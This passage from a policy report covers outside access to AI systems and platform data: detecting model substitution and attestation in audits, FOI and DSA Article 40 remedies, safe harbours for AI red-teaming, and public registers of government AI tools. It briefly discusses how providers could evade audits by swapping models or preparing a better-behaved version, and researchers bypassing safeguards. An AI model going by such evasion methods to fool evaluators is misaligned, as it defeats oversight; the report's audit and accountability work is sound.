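Researchers can look for model substitution by sending the same prompts to the audited system and, through ordinary accounts, to the public product. They should mix test questions with everyday ones and repeat the exercise over time. If the provider substitutes another model for 1% of answers, the 3/p rule means researchers need about 300 queries for a 95% chance of receiving at least one substituted answer, and many more to recognise a pattern.

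*API-TAIL* (2026) offers a better test of whether a public service is running the advertised model, for auditors who have that model's parameters. They collect answers from the service and calculate how likely the advertised model would have been to write each one. Too many improbable answers suggest that the provider has substituted another model. But an honest provider may have changed the hidden instructions or made the answers more random, so the auditors must first allow for such changes.

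This test is easiest with open models. For a closed model, the auditors could collect answers from the public service through ordinary accounts and bring them into a secure room, where the lab would let them run the calculation on the audited model. The lab would keep its parameters, and it couldn't easily tell in advance which purchases were the auditors'.

Attestation could provide stronger proof that the public model is the one that was audited. During the audit, the evaluator records a hash of the parameters, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The lab's public servers would then have to produce attestations with the same hash. An attestation from an enclave used only for the audit would not show which model those servers run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that an attestation from one chip may give auditors too little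 information about a system that runs on many chips.

A matching hash also wouldn't rule out changes outside the model. A lab could keep the same parameters but alter the standing instructions, filters or tools, any of which can change what users see. The attestation would have to cover these too, and the lab would need a way to record legitimate updates, which it may make often.

The comparisons with a public product don't work for a model that only the lab's employees use. Evaluators would have to visit and inspect the live system, including records of which version is running and what permissions it has. A copy made for outsiders may differ by accident, because labs constantly update their internal tools. A lab with weeks of notice before each visit could also prepare a better-behaved version, so evaluators need to be able to make some checks unannounced.

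## Which legal rules would prevent routine obstruction?

Requests under FOI law and under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act tend to fail at different points, so they need different remedies.

| | FOI law (US and UK) | Article 40(12), public data | Article 40(4), non-public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Anyone | Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at non-profits | Researchers at research organisations |
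| For what | Records that public bodies hold | Data already public on a very large service | Non-public data needed to study systemic risks |
| Who decides | The public body | The company | A national regulator |
| Deadline | 20 working days, with extensions | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days, with extensions |
| Burden of proof | Public body must justify withholding | Researcher | Researcher must qualify; company must justify an objection |
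| Remedy | Internal appeal, then a commissioner (UK) or a court | Complaint to a regulator; in Germany, a lawsuit | In Ireland, a review that can only recommend |
| Measured result | Full or partial release for 47% of closed US requests and about 40% of UK ones | X accepted 4.7% of applicants, TikTok 76% | 49 applications by May 2026, none approved by mid-September |

Freedom of information (FOI) officers mostly judge the record rather than the person asking, so FOI law is open to many people but yields few vendor secrets. A regulator that vets researchers can give them test results and individual records that no FOI officer could safely publish, but few researchers can pass the vetting.

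### Applications and deadlines

A standard form would remove the extra conditions that many companies have added to their own forms for public data. The EU already has one for non-public data, but the rejected application for TikTok data shows that researchers also need to know what evidence will be enough. Pierri and colleagues would add standard data-sharing agreements and sort datasets by sensitivity. A team that wanted monthly totals could then sign a ready-made contract, and only requests for sensitive data would need individual negotiation. Most of the work would be sorting the datasets, which regulators would have to do for each service.

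A holder that misses a deadline usually faces little penalty. Since 2007, US agencies that answer late have generally lost the right to charge search fees, yet their backlog grew by 27% in 2025. India's FOI law sets a fine of 250 rupees a day, up to 25,000 rupees, for the responsible official, but the commissions that enforce the law have seldom imposed it. The Netherlands used to pay requesters up to €1,260 for a late decision. Some people filed requests to collect the money, and the country ended these automatic payments for FOI requests in 2016. A penalty would probably work better if it applied automatically and the organisation paid it to the treasury.

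Default approval is a stronger measure. Mexico's 2002 FOI law treated an agency's silence as approval. An agency that missed its deadline had to release the record within ten working days at its own expense, unless the national information institute found the record confidential. That exception is essential, because otherwise one overworked official could cause the release of thousands of medical files. Default approval suits totals and finished documents. For sensitive platform data, a missed deadline could instead send the application to the company, which could still object. Some weak applications would reach companies, but companies would finally have to respond to a request.

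### Refusals and redactions

An organisation that must explain each refusal to release information can't rely on a general label such as "trade secret". When sued, American agencies usually have to give the court an itemised list of what they withheld and why, called a Vaughn index after a 1973 case, but requesters rarely get one before they sue. If DWP had been required to include a short version with its first refusal, it would have had to explain how disclosing how often it used its model could help a fraudster.

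The BOSCO case in Spain and the Sibanye case in South Africa both show that weak reasons for refusal can fail when examined. Both cases took years, though, and a duty to give reasons achieves little until someone independent tests them. Itemising thousands of emails would take a lot of staff time, so the law could let officials give reasons for similar records as a group. It could also limit companies in court to the reasons they gave in the original refusal, which would discourage them from inventing new ones later.

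US law already requires partial release, but a heavily redacted record can be nearly useless. A rule could also require agencies to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as California's SB 53 requires of labs. This takes little extra work and lets a reader see whether the missing information matters.

### Vetting, public logs and funding

Independent vetting takes the choice of researcher away from the company under study. In 2023 the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of disinformation researchers, proposed a specialist organisation to handle platform research (*Creating an Independent Intermediary Body to Facilitate Platform Research*). The EU gave the vetting to national regulators instead. They are independent of the companies but have not been quick, partly because they recheck each applicant's employment, funding and security for every application.

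The UK's system for giving researchers access to official statistics is a better model. It accredits a researcher for up to five years and approves each project separately. A platform or AI scheme could do the same, so that an accredited researcher's second study would need only a check of its purpose and data. The accrediting body would still need lawyers, security staff and people who understand the research, and would have to withdraw accreditation from researchers who misused data.

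A public log of decisions would help new applicants avoid earlier applicants' mistakes. If the EU's portal included anonymous summaries of rejections, others could have learned from the rejected TikTok application to submit documents in English or Irish. FOI bodies in several countries already keep disclosure logs, although many omit the reasons for refusal. Logs cost little, but publishing an entry too soon could reveal an investigation to the company or a research idea to a rival, so the regulator should be able to delay publication.

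None of this helps a team that can't afford to apply, and Pierri and colleagues note that the EU has planned no support for such teams. Columbia World Projects (2025) published a recommendation that funders pay for shared data-access infrastructure. A levy on large services could also pay for secure environments and small grants. The EU already charges designated services up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income for supervision. Companies may fight such a levy too. In 2025, Meta and TikTok won a ruling that the Commission had used the wrong procedure to set its supervision fee, though they still had to pay while the Commission corrected the mistake.

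### Appeals and publication

Clean Up the Internet, a British campaign group, suspected that technology companies had privately influenced Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, as it wrote its rules on illegal content. On 17 January 2025, the group's David Babbs asked Ofcom about its meetings with companies including Meta. The Information Commissioner issued a decision on 15 September, according to The National Archives' *David Babbs v The Information Commissioner & Anor*. Babbs appealed and lost in March 2026, as reported in Figueiredo (2026), *UK's Ofcom wins legal challenge over secrecy surrounding meetings with Big Tech*. The judge found Ofcom's refusal lawful, but Babbs had waited a long time for that ruling, 14 months from his request. The group planned a further appeal.

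Courts can move faster, as they did when Democracy Reporting International won its order against X almost eight weeks before Hungary's election. The law could set deadlines for appeal bodies to decide all access disputes, with shorter ones before an election. These bodies would need more staff, and a hurried judge might order the release of material that can't be taken back. Whoever holds the material should therefore hand over the undisputed part at once and keep the rest until the decision.

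Some companies also want to see results before publication, which is reasonable if they are checking for personal data or an unrepaired security flaw. The EU's AI Code of Practice normally limits the delay to publication to 30 business days for the evaluators it covers, but the code is too new for anyone to know whether labs comply. The law could give every company a similar period to comment, while leaving the final decision to the researchers. It would have to allow a longer delay for a flaw that criminals could exploit and the company couldn't repair in time.

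### The platforms' challenge to Ofcom

Litigation can delay a powerful regulator as well as a small charity. In February 2026 Ofcom sent Meta, TikTok and X formal notices demanding six kinds of information, including user numbers, content moderation figures and how often British users appealed against moderation decisions. Parliament had given Ofcom the power to demand any information it needed for its online safety work, and to fine companies up to 10% of global turnover for the most serious breaches of the Online Safety Act.

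The companies took Ofcom to the High Court. *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that X called the notice the most burdensome it had received from any regulator. Meta complained that Ofcom wanted detailed information about seven of its services without a clear regulatory purpose. Ofcom replied that it needed the figures to judge whether the new rules were working and that it had already narrowed its request.

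TikTok's main objection was that Ofcom was evading the safeguards on transparency reports, which the Online Safety Act covers under a separate system. The judges agreed that a public body can't use a general power to get around the limits on a specific one. But they found that the two powers had different purposes, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026). Transparency reports exist to inform the public, while Ofcom wanted the figures for its own use. The companies also claimed that Ofcom had made up its mind in advance. The court held that the regulator could want the data from the start as long as it remained open to persuasion, and noted that Ofcom had consulted the companies first.

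The companies lost on 30 October, about eight months after the notices. *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom* (Hudson, 2026) reported that they must now provide the data. TikTok was still considering the judgment, according to *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (The Straits Times, 2026), so an appeal could cause further delay.

Companies have a right to challenge a demand that could cost them millions of pounds, and this ruling should make later challenges harder. But a university doesn't have Ofcom's legal budget or its power to fine. The ruling also gives outside researchers nothing directly, because the court thought Ofcom might not be allowed to publish the data. Courts could at least hear such cases sooner. In *Meta Platforms Inc -v- Ofcom* (High Court, 2026), a separate case brought by Meta, the judge proposed moving a November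 hearing to an earlier date.

### Legal and technical safe harbours

Some researchers can test an AI product through an ordinary account without requesting access, but they may still be banned or sued for it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney did so most often. It repeatedly banned an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work, and he lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees.

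Longpre and colleagues found that fear of a ban also led researchers to study milder problems or share their findings only with friends. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who do such research, so it can't show how common the problem is, and it leaves out anyone too worried to start.

They propose that labs make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a lab agrees not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow its rules for reporting flaws. The lab would treat their testing as authorised, waive any conflicting terms of service, and vouch for them if somebody else sued. In return, researchers would avoid harming users, stop if they came across personal data, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

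A lab should not be the only judge of whether someone acted in good faith. In 2024, both Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question. A promise that depends on the lab's own judgment is least reliable when a researcher has found something embarrassing.

The second promise is a technical safe harbour, which protects the researcher's account. This is harder to arrange because a researcher and a criminal may type exactly the same request for bomb-making instructions, and an automated filter can't tell them apart. Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions:

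- **Approval in advance:** universities or non-profits vet researchers and issue them with traceable keys to the lab's system. The institution is responsible for any misuse of its keys. Meta's social media data already reaches some academics in a similar way, through the University of Michigan.
- **Appeal afterwards:** a banned researcher gets a prompt, reasoned review, ideally by someone outside the lab, and recovers the account if the work was legitimate.

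Labs could offer both advance approval and appeals. Advance approval suits tests involving weapons or hacking, where the lab has the most reason to block an unknown user. But it would exclude many independent researchers, and a university that is liable for misuse may become as cautious as the lab. Anyone can appeal, but the decision may come too late for a study that depends on daily testing.

### What labs have adopted

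After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The scope remained somewhat ambiguous, but most labs promised protection only for research on traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support researchers if a third party sues them. The safe harbour covers unexpected AI behaviour as well as conventional security flaws. It is voluntary, and frontier labs have generally kept tighter control of their own programmes, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

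In its policy, as CyberScoop describes it, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish flaws but asks them to coordinate the timing. It also tells them to do only the minimum needed to prove a flaw exists. That rule is sensible for someone who has found a way into a customer database, but it fits AI safety research poorly because a single harmful answer doesn't show how often the model gives such answers.

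These promises and the EU's Code of Practice protect invited evaluators the most and ordinary account holders the least.

### American computer-crime and copyright law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows prosecutions and civil lawsuits for accessing a computer without permission. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Supreme Court ruled that he had not violated the Act, because he had misused information he was allowed to access rather than entered a forbidden part of a computer.

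By that reasoning, a paying customer who asks a chatbot a prohibited question probably commits no computer crime. But the court left open whether a contract can make part of a system off limits, and a prompt that defeats a safeguard looks more like a break-in than an ordinary question does. Someone who opens a new account after a ban has an even weaker case, because the lab has withdrawn all permission.

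Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne told CyberScoop that this doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. For example, a study of whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women may involve no security flaw. The policy also doesn't prevent companies from suing, and a later administration could change it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) points out that Congress has encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research.

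Copyright law adds a smaller risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and a lab could argue that its safeguards are such locks. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other faults in AI models. The Library of Congress, which decides on exemptions every three years, refused in October 2024. The Copyright Office had advised it that the research was important but that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over accounts rather than from section 1201. The next decision is due in 2027.

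Even with an exemption, a company could suspend a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. Congress could remove both risks for research that meets set conditions. It could also address criminal liability, which no company can waive. For example, testing whether an image generator produces child abuse material may be a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed a legal exception for such tests, limited to testers it authorises.

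### The American and British access proposals

The US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would create a right similar to the one in Article 40. In the 2023 version, researchers would send proposals to the National Science Foundation. If the foundation approved a proposal, the platform would have to supply the data under privacy rules set with the Federal Trade Commission. The bill would also protect researchers who collect public posts automatically and follow privacy safeguards. Senators from both parties have since reintroduced it, according to Boutopoulou, but Congress has not passed it.

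Choosing a science funder has a clear advantage over the EU's approach because the funder's staff assess research plans every day and wouldn't have to learn how from the first applicants. They know less about platform data and privacy law, so a second agency would have to help. The bill covers social media platforms, so it would not give researchers access to a lab's models.

Britain has passed a law but doesn't yet have a scheme. Section 125 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets ministers write regulations requiring online services to give information to independent researchers who study online safety. The regulations can:

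- set up an application procedure and an appeal;
- create a new body to run the scheme;
- charge fees to both researchers and companies;
- enforce the duty with fines, inspections and criminal offences.

The regulations can't require a breach of data protection law or the release of legally privileged material. The Act has no similar bar for trade secrets, so ministers would have to decide how to protect them. The regulations can include smaller services, which Article 40 leaves out. But the power covers only services that the Online Safety Act regulates, so researchers could not use it to examine a lab's unreleased model.

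The power took full effect in August 2025. In March 2026, a minister told Parliament that the government had not yet published a consultation on the regulations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026).

Ofcom's *Researchers’ access to information from regulated services* (2025) sets out three options for ministers. They could clarify what the law already allows, require companies to run their own access schemes under a regulator, or appoint an independent intermediary to manage access. Clarifying the law would cost little but add little non-public data. Company-run schemes would avoid the need for a new vetting body, but researchers would have no say in which data the companies offered. An intermediary could pass individual requests to companies or hold the data itself. Ofcom warns that this would be expensive and is unsure whether any existing organisation has the skills to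 do it.

A taskforce of academics and policy experts reached similar conclusions in September 2026. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) lists the taskforce's three recommendations: clearer guidance on scraping, better ways for users to donate their own data, and a statutory intermediary to accredit researchers and manage secure access. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, says the intermediary would be introduced in stages, starting with the legal foundations. A legal safe harbour for scraping could follow the guidance in the medium term.

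Given the EU's experience, it is sensible to pursue several routes at once, because scraping and data donation can continue while a new body learns to vet researchers. Donation may be particularly useful for chatbots, because ChatGPT users can export their own histories and give them to a university. Volunteers may differ from other users, and few would donate their most embarrassing chats, but researchers could begin without the lab's permission.

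### Accredited auditors

Accreditation is meant to stop labs from choosing incompetent or friendly evaluators. Stanford researchers made an early proposal for an independent board to review requests for deeper access to AI models, according to Longpre and colleagues. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by its models.

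SB 813 shows how accreditation can go wrong. A certifier that depends on developers for business has a reason to be lenient, and a bad certificate could make it harder for an injured person to win compensation. The United States has partly addressed a similar problem in accounting. Since the Enron scandal, a public board has registered and inspected the firms that audit listed companies, and it can fine or ban them. But companies still choose and pay their auditors, and inspectors still find faulty audits.

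The Digital Services Act already requires very large services to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, can't be paid according to the result and can't stay for more than ten consecutive years. The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, then publish the report with any necessary redactions. Large accountancy and consulting firms have done much of this work. These audits check whether a company meets its duties under the Act, so they don't replace academic research on other questions.

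For frontier labs, an accreditation body could publish how often each evaluator's findings turned out to be wrong. It could let small specialist groups qualify by accrediting them only for biology or cybersecurity. The law would also have to require labs to admit an accredited evaluator, preferably one chosen by someone other than the lab.

### Objections to stronger access rights

*Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, published on Project DISCO, a technology trade association's blog, gives the industry's case against a broad British scheme. The association argues that researchers could identify people by combining a platform's data with other datasets, that hostile states could pose as academics, and that careless applicants could send many complicated requests with little effort. It would start by giving researchers defined sets of aggregate data.

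These risks are real, and totals are a good place to start. But if companies defined all the datasets, they would decide which questions researchers could answer. A secure research environment makes it much harder to combine datasets, and a modest fee or a limit on simultaneous requests would discourage careless applications. The blog also criticises the EU for giving companies 15 days to respond, but under the final rules that is the deadline for objecting, not for delivering the data.

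Security is a greater concern for AI models without safeguards, so a legal right of access should vary with the danger. The law could protect many people who test released products, but allow only vetted teams to test models without safeguards, and only on the lab's premises if necessary.

American companies can also object that forced disclosure violates their freedom of speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that a California law probably violated this freedom by making platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The court saw this as forcing a company to express opinions on controversial subjects. A duty to supply existing data to researchers is easier to defend because the company doesn't have to take a position, though American courts have not settled the question.

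A government that could see who posted what might press platforms to remove lawful criticism. US officials have cited this fear to justify visa restrictions on European researchers and campaigners. Sending data directly to researchers, without giving regulators a copy, reduces the risk of such pressure. The law could also forbid officials from using the researchers' access to identify individual users.

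The critics with the least power worry instead that vetting will create a small group of approved insiders. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI improved their chances of access. A public vetting body could also come to favour some applicants, especially rich universities that employ lawyers to fill in the forms. To guard against this, it could publish its acceptance rates by type of institution and let a separate body hear appeals. Safe harbours would also help outsiders who never get approval, because the protection depends on how people conduct their research rather than who they are.

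## How could researchers get regular access to government AI systems?

Outsiders who want to study a government AI system usually have to find out that it exists, request records, argue about exemptions, and start again when the agency updates the model. Governments could spare them much of this work by listing their systems publicly, buying software on terms that allow testing, and keeping research files that approved outsiders can use.

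### Public registers

The UK's register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), has been mandatory for central government since February 2024. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), departments must publish an entry for any tool, including a pilot, that significantly influences decisions about people or interacts directly with the public. The register held 125 entries in spring 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, and ministries had published entries for all the qualifying tools they had identified by March 2025.

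Outsiders can't tell how many tools the ministries failed to identify. Ian Murray, a technology minister, told Parliament that the government has no central count of the AI tools it uses (Murray, 2026, *Government Departments*). The register is based on policy, not law, and the government enforces it through budgets. Murray said a team must commit to publishing an entry before it receives money for a tool. But official guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), says that teams that answer "no" to this commitment won't automatically have their request rejected, as long as they explain why.

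At least two important tools were missing from the register in June 2026. The Home Office uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews and to help caseworkers search its policy documents on applicants' home countries. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* found neither tool in the register, although both were in full use. The interview tool looks well within scope, because the policy's examples include software that summarises submissions from the public for an official who will make a decision. In the pilot, 9% of the tool's summaries were too flawed to use.

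The Home Office completed equality and data protection assessments for both tools before the pilots began, according to a minister's answer in *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), but had not published them. It planned to release an updated equality assessment later and had not decided whether to publish the data protection assessments.

The register's exemptions come from FOI law. Officials treat the full entry as if someone had requested it under FOI and remove whatever they would withhold. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing. DWP has since cited this policy in an FOI dispute, according to an ICO decision. That argument is circular, because the policy lets a department leave out only what FOI law already allows it to withhold.

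American federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses, 1,818 of which agencies had deployed or piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, meaning the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must also report on testing, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for these uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of this information.

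An agency can avoid the extra reporting by deciding that a use isn't high-impact. The previous administration's rules covered AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome, a lower bar than the current "principal basis". Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across two years and found that agencies had downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and upgraded eight. A poor rating from a tool that evaluates job applicants could keep someone from being hired, but in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that such tools probably aren't high-impact either, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

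Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to make high-impact uses comply with the rules or end them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* reported that the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among those that had not posted updated inventories. Entries can also arrive late. Immigration agents began using Mobile Fortify, an app that checks faces and fingerprints against government records, in May 2025. According to FedScoop, the news site 404 Media revealed the app before it appeared in the inventory.

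The Dutch government's register, launched in December 2022, has more than a thousand entries, many from municipalities. It covers the local bodies that the British mandate leaves out, but registration has been largely voluntary, so a missing entry is weak evidence that a system isn't in use.

The EU's AI Act will create a database of high-risk systems. Public bodies that use one will have to register it and summarise their assessments of its effects on fundamental rights and privacy. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only regulators can see, and they don't have to include the summaries. Researchers may have to wait for the public part, because the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

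An entry is most useful for deciding what to request next. Someone who knows a tool's name, supplier and purpose can ask for its contract or bias test instead of "all documents about AI". But nobody can measure a model's errors from a description, and some descriptions are poor. Australia made AI transparency statements mandatory for most federal agencies in February 2025. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many were hard to find or contained little information.

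### Access terms in contracts

Contractors helped develop 72% of the fully deployed federal AI uses for which agencies gave details, according to Brookings. An agency has the most bargaining power over these contractors before it signs a contract. If it asks three years later for the results of a bias test, the contractor can refuse or charge for them.

Under existing British policy, departments should say in the invitation to tender that vendors whose tools affect the public "should be comfortable with this level of transparency". Suppliers must provide enough information for a register entry, subject to commercial exemptions (Murray, 2025, *Public Sector*). The policy helps get a description of the tool published, but it doesn't give anyone the right to test the tool.

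The EU's model contract clauses for public purchases of AI, which grew out of clauses written by the city of Amsterdam, go further and let the buyer audit the supplier. Buyers don't have to use them. An agency that wanted outside researchers to study a benefits model would need a contract that:

- makes the agency the owner of all scores, logs and test results, with the right to publish error rates;
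- lets the agency, and researchers it approves, run the model on real and invented cases;
- requires the vendor to keep a working copy of each version for several years;
- lists in advance anything the vendor considers a trade secret, with reasons;
- carries the same duties over to subcontractors.

The first term would have helped the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which couldn't get the validation results for Fraudcaster.

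Vendors have fair objections. A competitor could learn a lot from a model's code, and a company with 200 council customers can't host 200 separate audits. Small firms may also struggle to pay for them. Amsterdam's clauses deal with the first problem by separating information the city can publish, such as the model's purpose and the data behind it, from technical details that only an auditor sees. Councils could avoid repeated audits by commissioning one audit of the shared product, then checking how it performs on their own residents.

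Some vendors may also worry that publishing their error rate will make them look worse than a rival that doesn't publish its own. Governments should respond by putting the same disclosure terms in every tender, so that no company loses business by being open, rather than by keeping error rates secret from the people the models score.

### How researchers already use confidential records

Governments have let outsiders work with tax, health and census records for decades. Many statistical agencies use the Five Safes, a test that Britain's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s, to decide whom to admit. The agencies consider whether the people, project, data, setting and outputs are safe. Strength in one area can offset weakness in another, so researchers may see very detailed records if they work in a secure room and staff check everything they take out.

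In December 2022, the United States began using a single application form for a similar test. Researchers use the Standard Application Process to request confidential data from 16 federal statistical agencies. They must explain why public data can't answer their question, and reviewers then consider the same five points, according to the *Supporting Statement* from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which runs the process.

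NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) shows that researchers submitted 317 applications in 2025. Reviews took an average of 53 days when one agency held the data (the limit is 84) and 129 days when several did (the limit is 168). The EU's portal for platform data had led to no approvals in almost eleven months. The comparison slightly favours the US agencies, because they had run research programmes for years before they adopted a common form.

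After approval, applicants must still meet each agency's security requirements, which may include a background check. The review times don't include this step. In 2025 four agencies paused applications or withdrew data, mostly for lack of staff, even though the law requires agencies to consider applications. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended access to all but six of its datasets and cancelled nearly all projects that used the others. A freeze on personnel work kept the tax service's statistics unit from starting projects it had approved in 2024.

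The process currently covers statistical agencies, but the agencies that pay benefits run the AI models. Social Security's research unit takes part, but nobody has applied for its data, and officials are still working to get that data into the catalogue. NCSES is finishing a procedure for other agencies to join, but they would have to ask, and an agency with an embarrassing model has little reason to do so.

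### A research file for a benefits model

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model like DWP's to decide which claims its staff should check. It could create a research file with a working copy of each version of the model and one row for every claim. Each row would hold the claim's inputs, score and model version, the caseworker's decision, the result of any appeal, and the claimant's age, sex, nationality and disability where known. The agency would also include results from checks on a random sample of claims that the model did not flag.

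A researcher uses the file to compare two groups of 100,000 claimants. The model flags 5,000 people in the first group and 2,000 in the second, and caseworkers uphold a fifth of the flags in both. The model has wrongly flagged 4,000 people in the first group and 1,600 in the second, even though the share of flags upheld is equal.

The random checks help to show whether a difference in fraud explains this. If 1% of the unflagged claims in each group prove fraudulent, the totals are

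first group: 1,000 caught + 950 missed = 1,950

second group: 400 caught + 980 missed = 1,380

The first group commits 1.4 times as much fraud but receives 2.5 times as many wrong flags. The model catches about half of the fraud in the first group and less than a third in the second. An outsider couldn't calculate any of this from flag rates alone.

The random sample is the expensive part. With 2,000 checks per group, the researcher would find about 20 fraudulent claims in each, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%. More checks would narrow that range, but they would also mean investigating more honest people whose claims gave no reason for suspicion.

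With the working copy, the researcher could also change one input, such as nationality, and see how that affects the scores. Lighthouse Reports did this with Rotterdam's model, but here the model would stay on the agency's computers. The Five Safes fit this arrangement fairly well.

| Test | How it could apply to a benefits model |
|---|---|
| Safe people | Trained, accredited researchers with no financial tie to the agency or vendor |
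| Safe projects | Studies of errors, fairness or cost; no searches for ways to evade the model |
| Safe data | Consistent codes in place of names and case numbers; ages in bands |
| Safe settings | A secure environment where researchers can run the model but not copy it |
| Safe outputs | Staff release totals and error rates after checking for personal details, trade secrets and exact thresholds |

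Statistical agencies designed the test to protect the people in the data. With a benefits model, officials might also block an output to protect a vendor's secrets or avoid helping fraudsters. The rules should therefore state that researchers may always publish error rates and differences between groups when the groups are large enough.

The choice of reviewer matters even more. Under the American process, the agency that owns the data decides on applications and hears appeals against its own refusals. This works tolerably for a labour survey, because a study of wages rarely embarrasses the statisticians who collected the data. But a study of a benefits model could easily embarrass the agency that runs it, so someone outside that agency should decide whether to grant access.

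German regulators have asked for something similar. Germany's draft research data law would create a national centre where researchers could link official records, and a November 2026 revision extended it to social data. The privacy regulators of Germany's states, the Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder (2026), want an independent panel from several disciplines to help review applications. They also object that the revision dropped a public register of applications. They want at least the institution, topic and data sources of each approved project published, which would take little extra work.

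A research file can contain only what the agency records. In August 2026 the US National Archives advised that using AI does not automatically create a federal record (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). That is reasonable when an official asks a chatbot to tidy up an email, but when a model scores benefit claims, the law or the contract should require the agency to keep every score and the inputs used to produce it.

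Researchers may generally use such files only for statistics. They could report that the model had wrongly flagged 4,000 people, but they couldn't contact those people or help one of them appeal. The agency would have to find those people itself, and a good scheme would give it a deadline to respond to the findings.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Amsterdam has shown that a city can open a model this far. It built Smart Check to flag welfare applications for closer review, and tried hard to make it fair. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how much each input adds to a score. The city also consulted academics, outside experts and a council that represents benefit recipients.

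Amsterdam later gave Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* internal documents, several versions of the model, and data on how it had assessed real applicants. The reporters could therefore compare the bias across versions, which the Rotterdam disclosure had not allowed.

The first version of the model wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than other applicants, even though it didn't use nationality. The developers gave some training examples more weight than others, and the gap shrank in tests. But when Amsterdam tried the model on live applications in 2023, it instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the pilot that November.

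The live results came from a short trial, so chance may explain some of the reversal. But a researcher who had seen only the corrected model's test results would have thought the problem was largely solved. This is a strong argument for regularly adding new outcomes to a research file instead of auditing a model once before launch.

The access still depended on the city's goodwill, and the public learned the full story only in June 2025, a year and a half after the pilot ended. Amsterdam had stopped using the model, so it risked less by giving researchers access than DWP would with the Advances model. The data also couldn't settle every dispute. The recipients' council had opposed the project from the start, partly because it treated people who needed help as suspects, which would have been true even with a perfectly unbiased model.

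### Policing, immigration and defence

Public registers are weakest for the systems that can do people the most harm. British police forces don't have to use the ATRS, and DSIT could find only two police entries when it answered an FOI request. The US Department of Justice says its inventory is incomplete because it withheld some information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Privacy International spent a year sending FOI requests before it got documents on a Home Office tool that recommends migrants for enforcement action (*PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*).

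In the US, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory of individual AI uses. Britain's Ministry of Defence doesn't centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and relies on individual staff to check the output, as Thomas (2026) reports in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*. Even a reviewer with the highest security clearance would have no central log of this use to inspect at the ministry.

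Some of this secrecy is necessary, because an enemy could exploit a known blind spot in a targeting system. Accuracy figures are usually safer to release. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the facial recognition software that police use to search their national database, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. At one setting, the false match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

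Open advisory panels can also work in policing. West Midlands Police submits its data projects to an ethics committee that publishes its papers. In 2020 those papers showed that a coding error had made a model for predicting violent crime look far more accurate than it was. The police had found the error themselves, but the public would probably never have heard of it without the committee.

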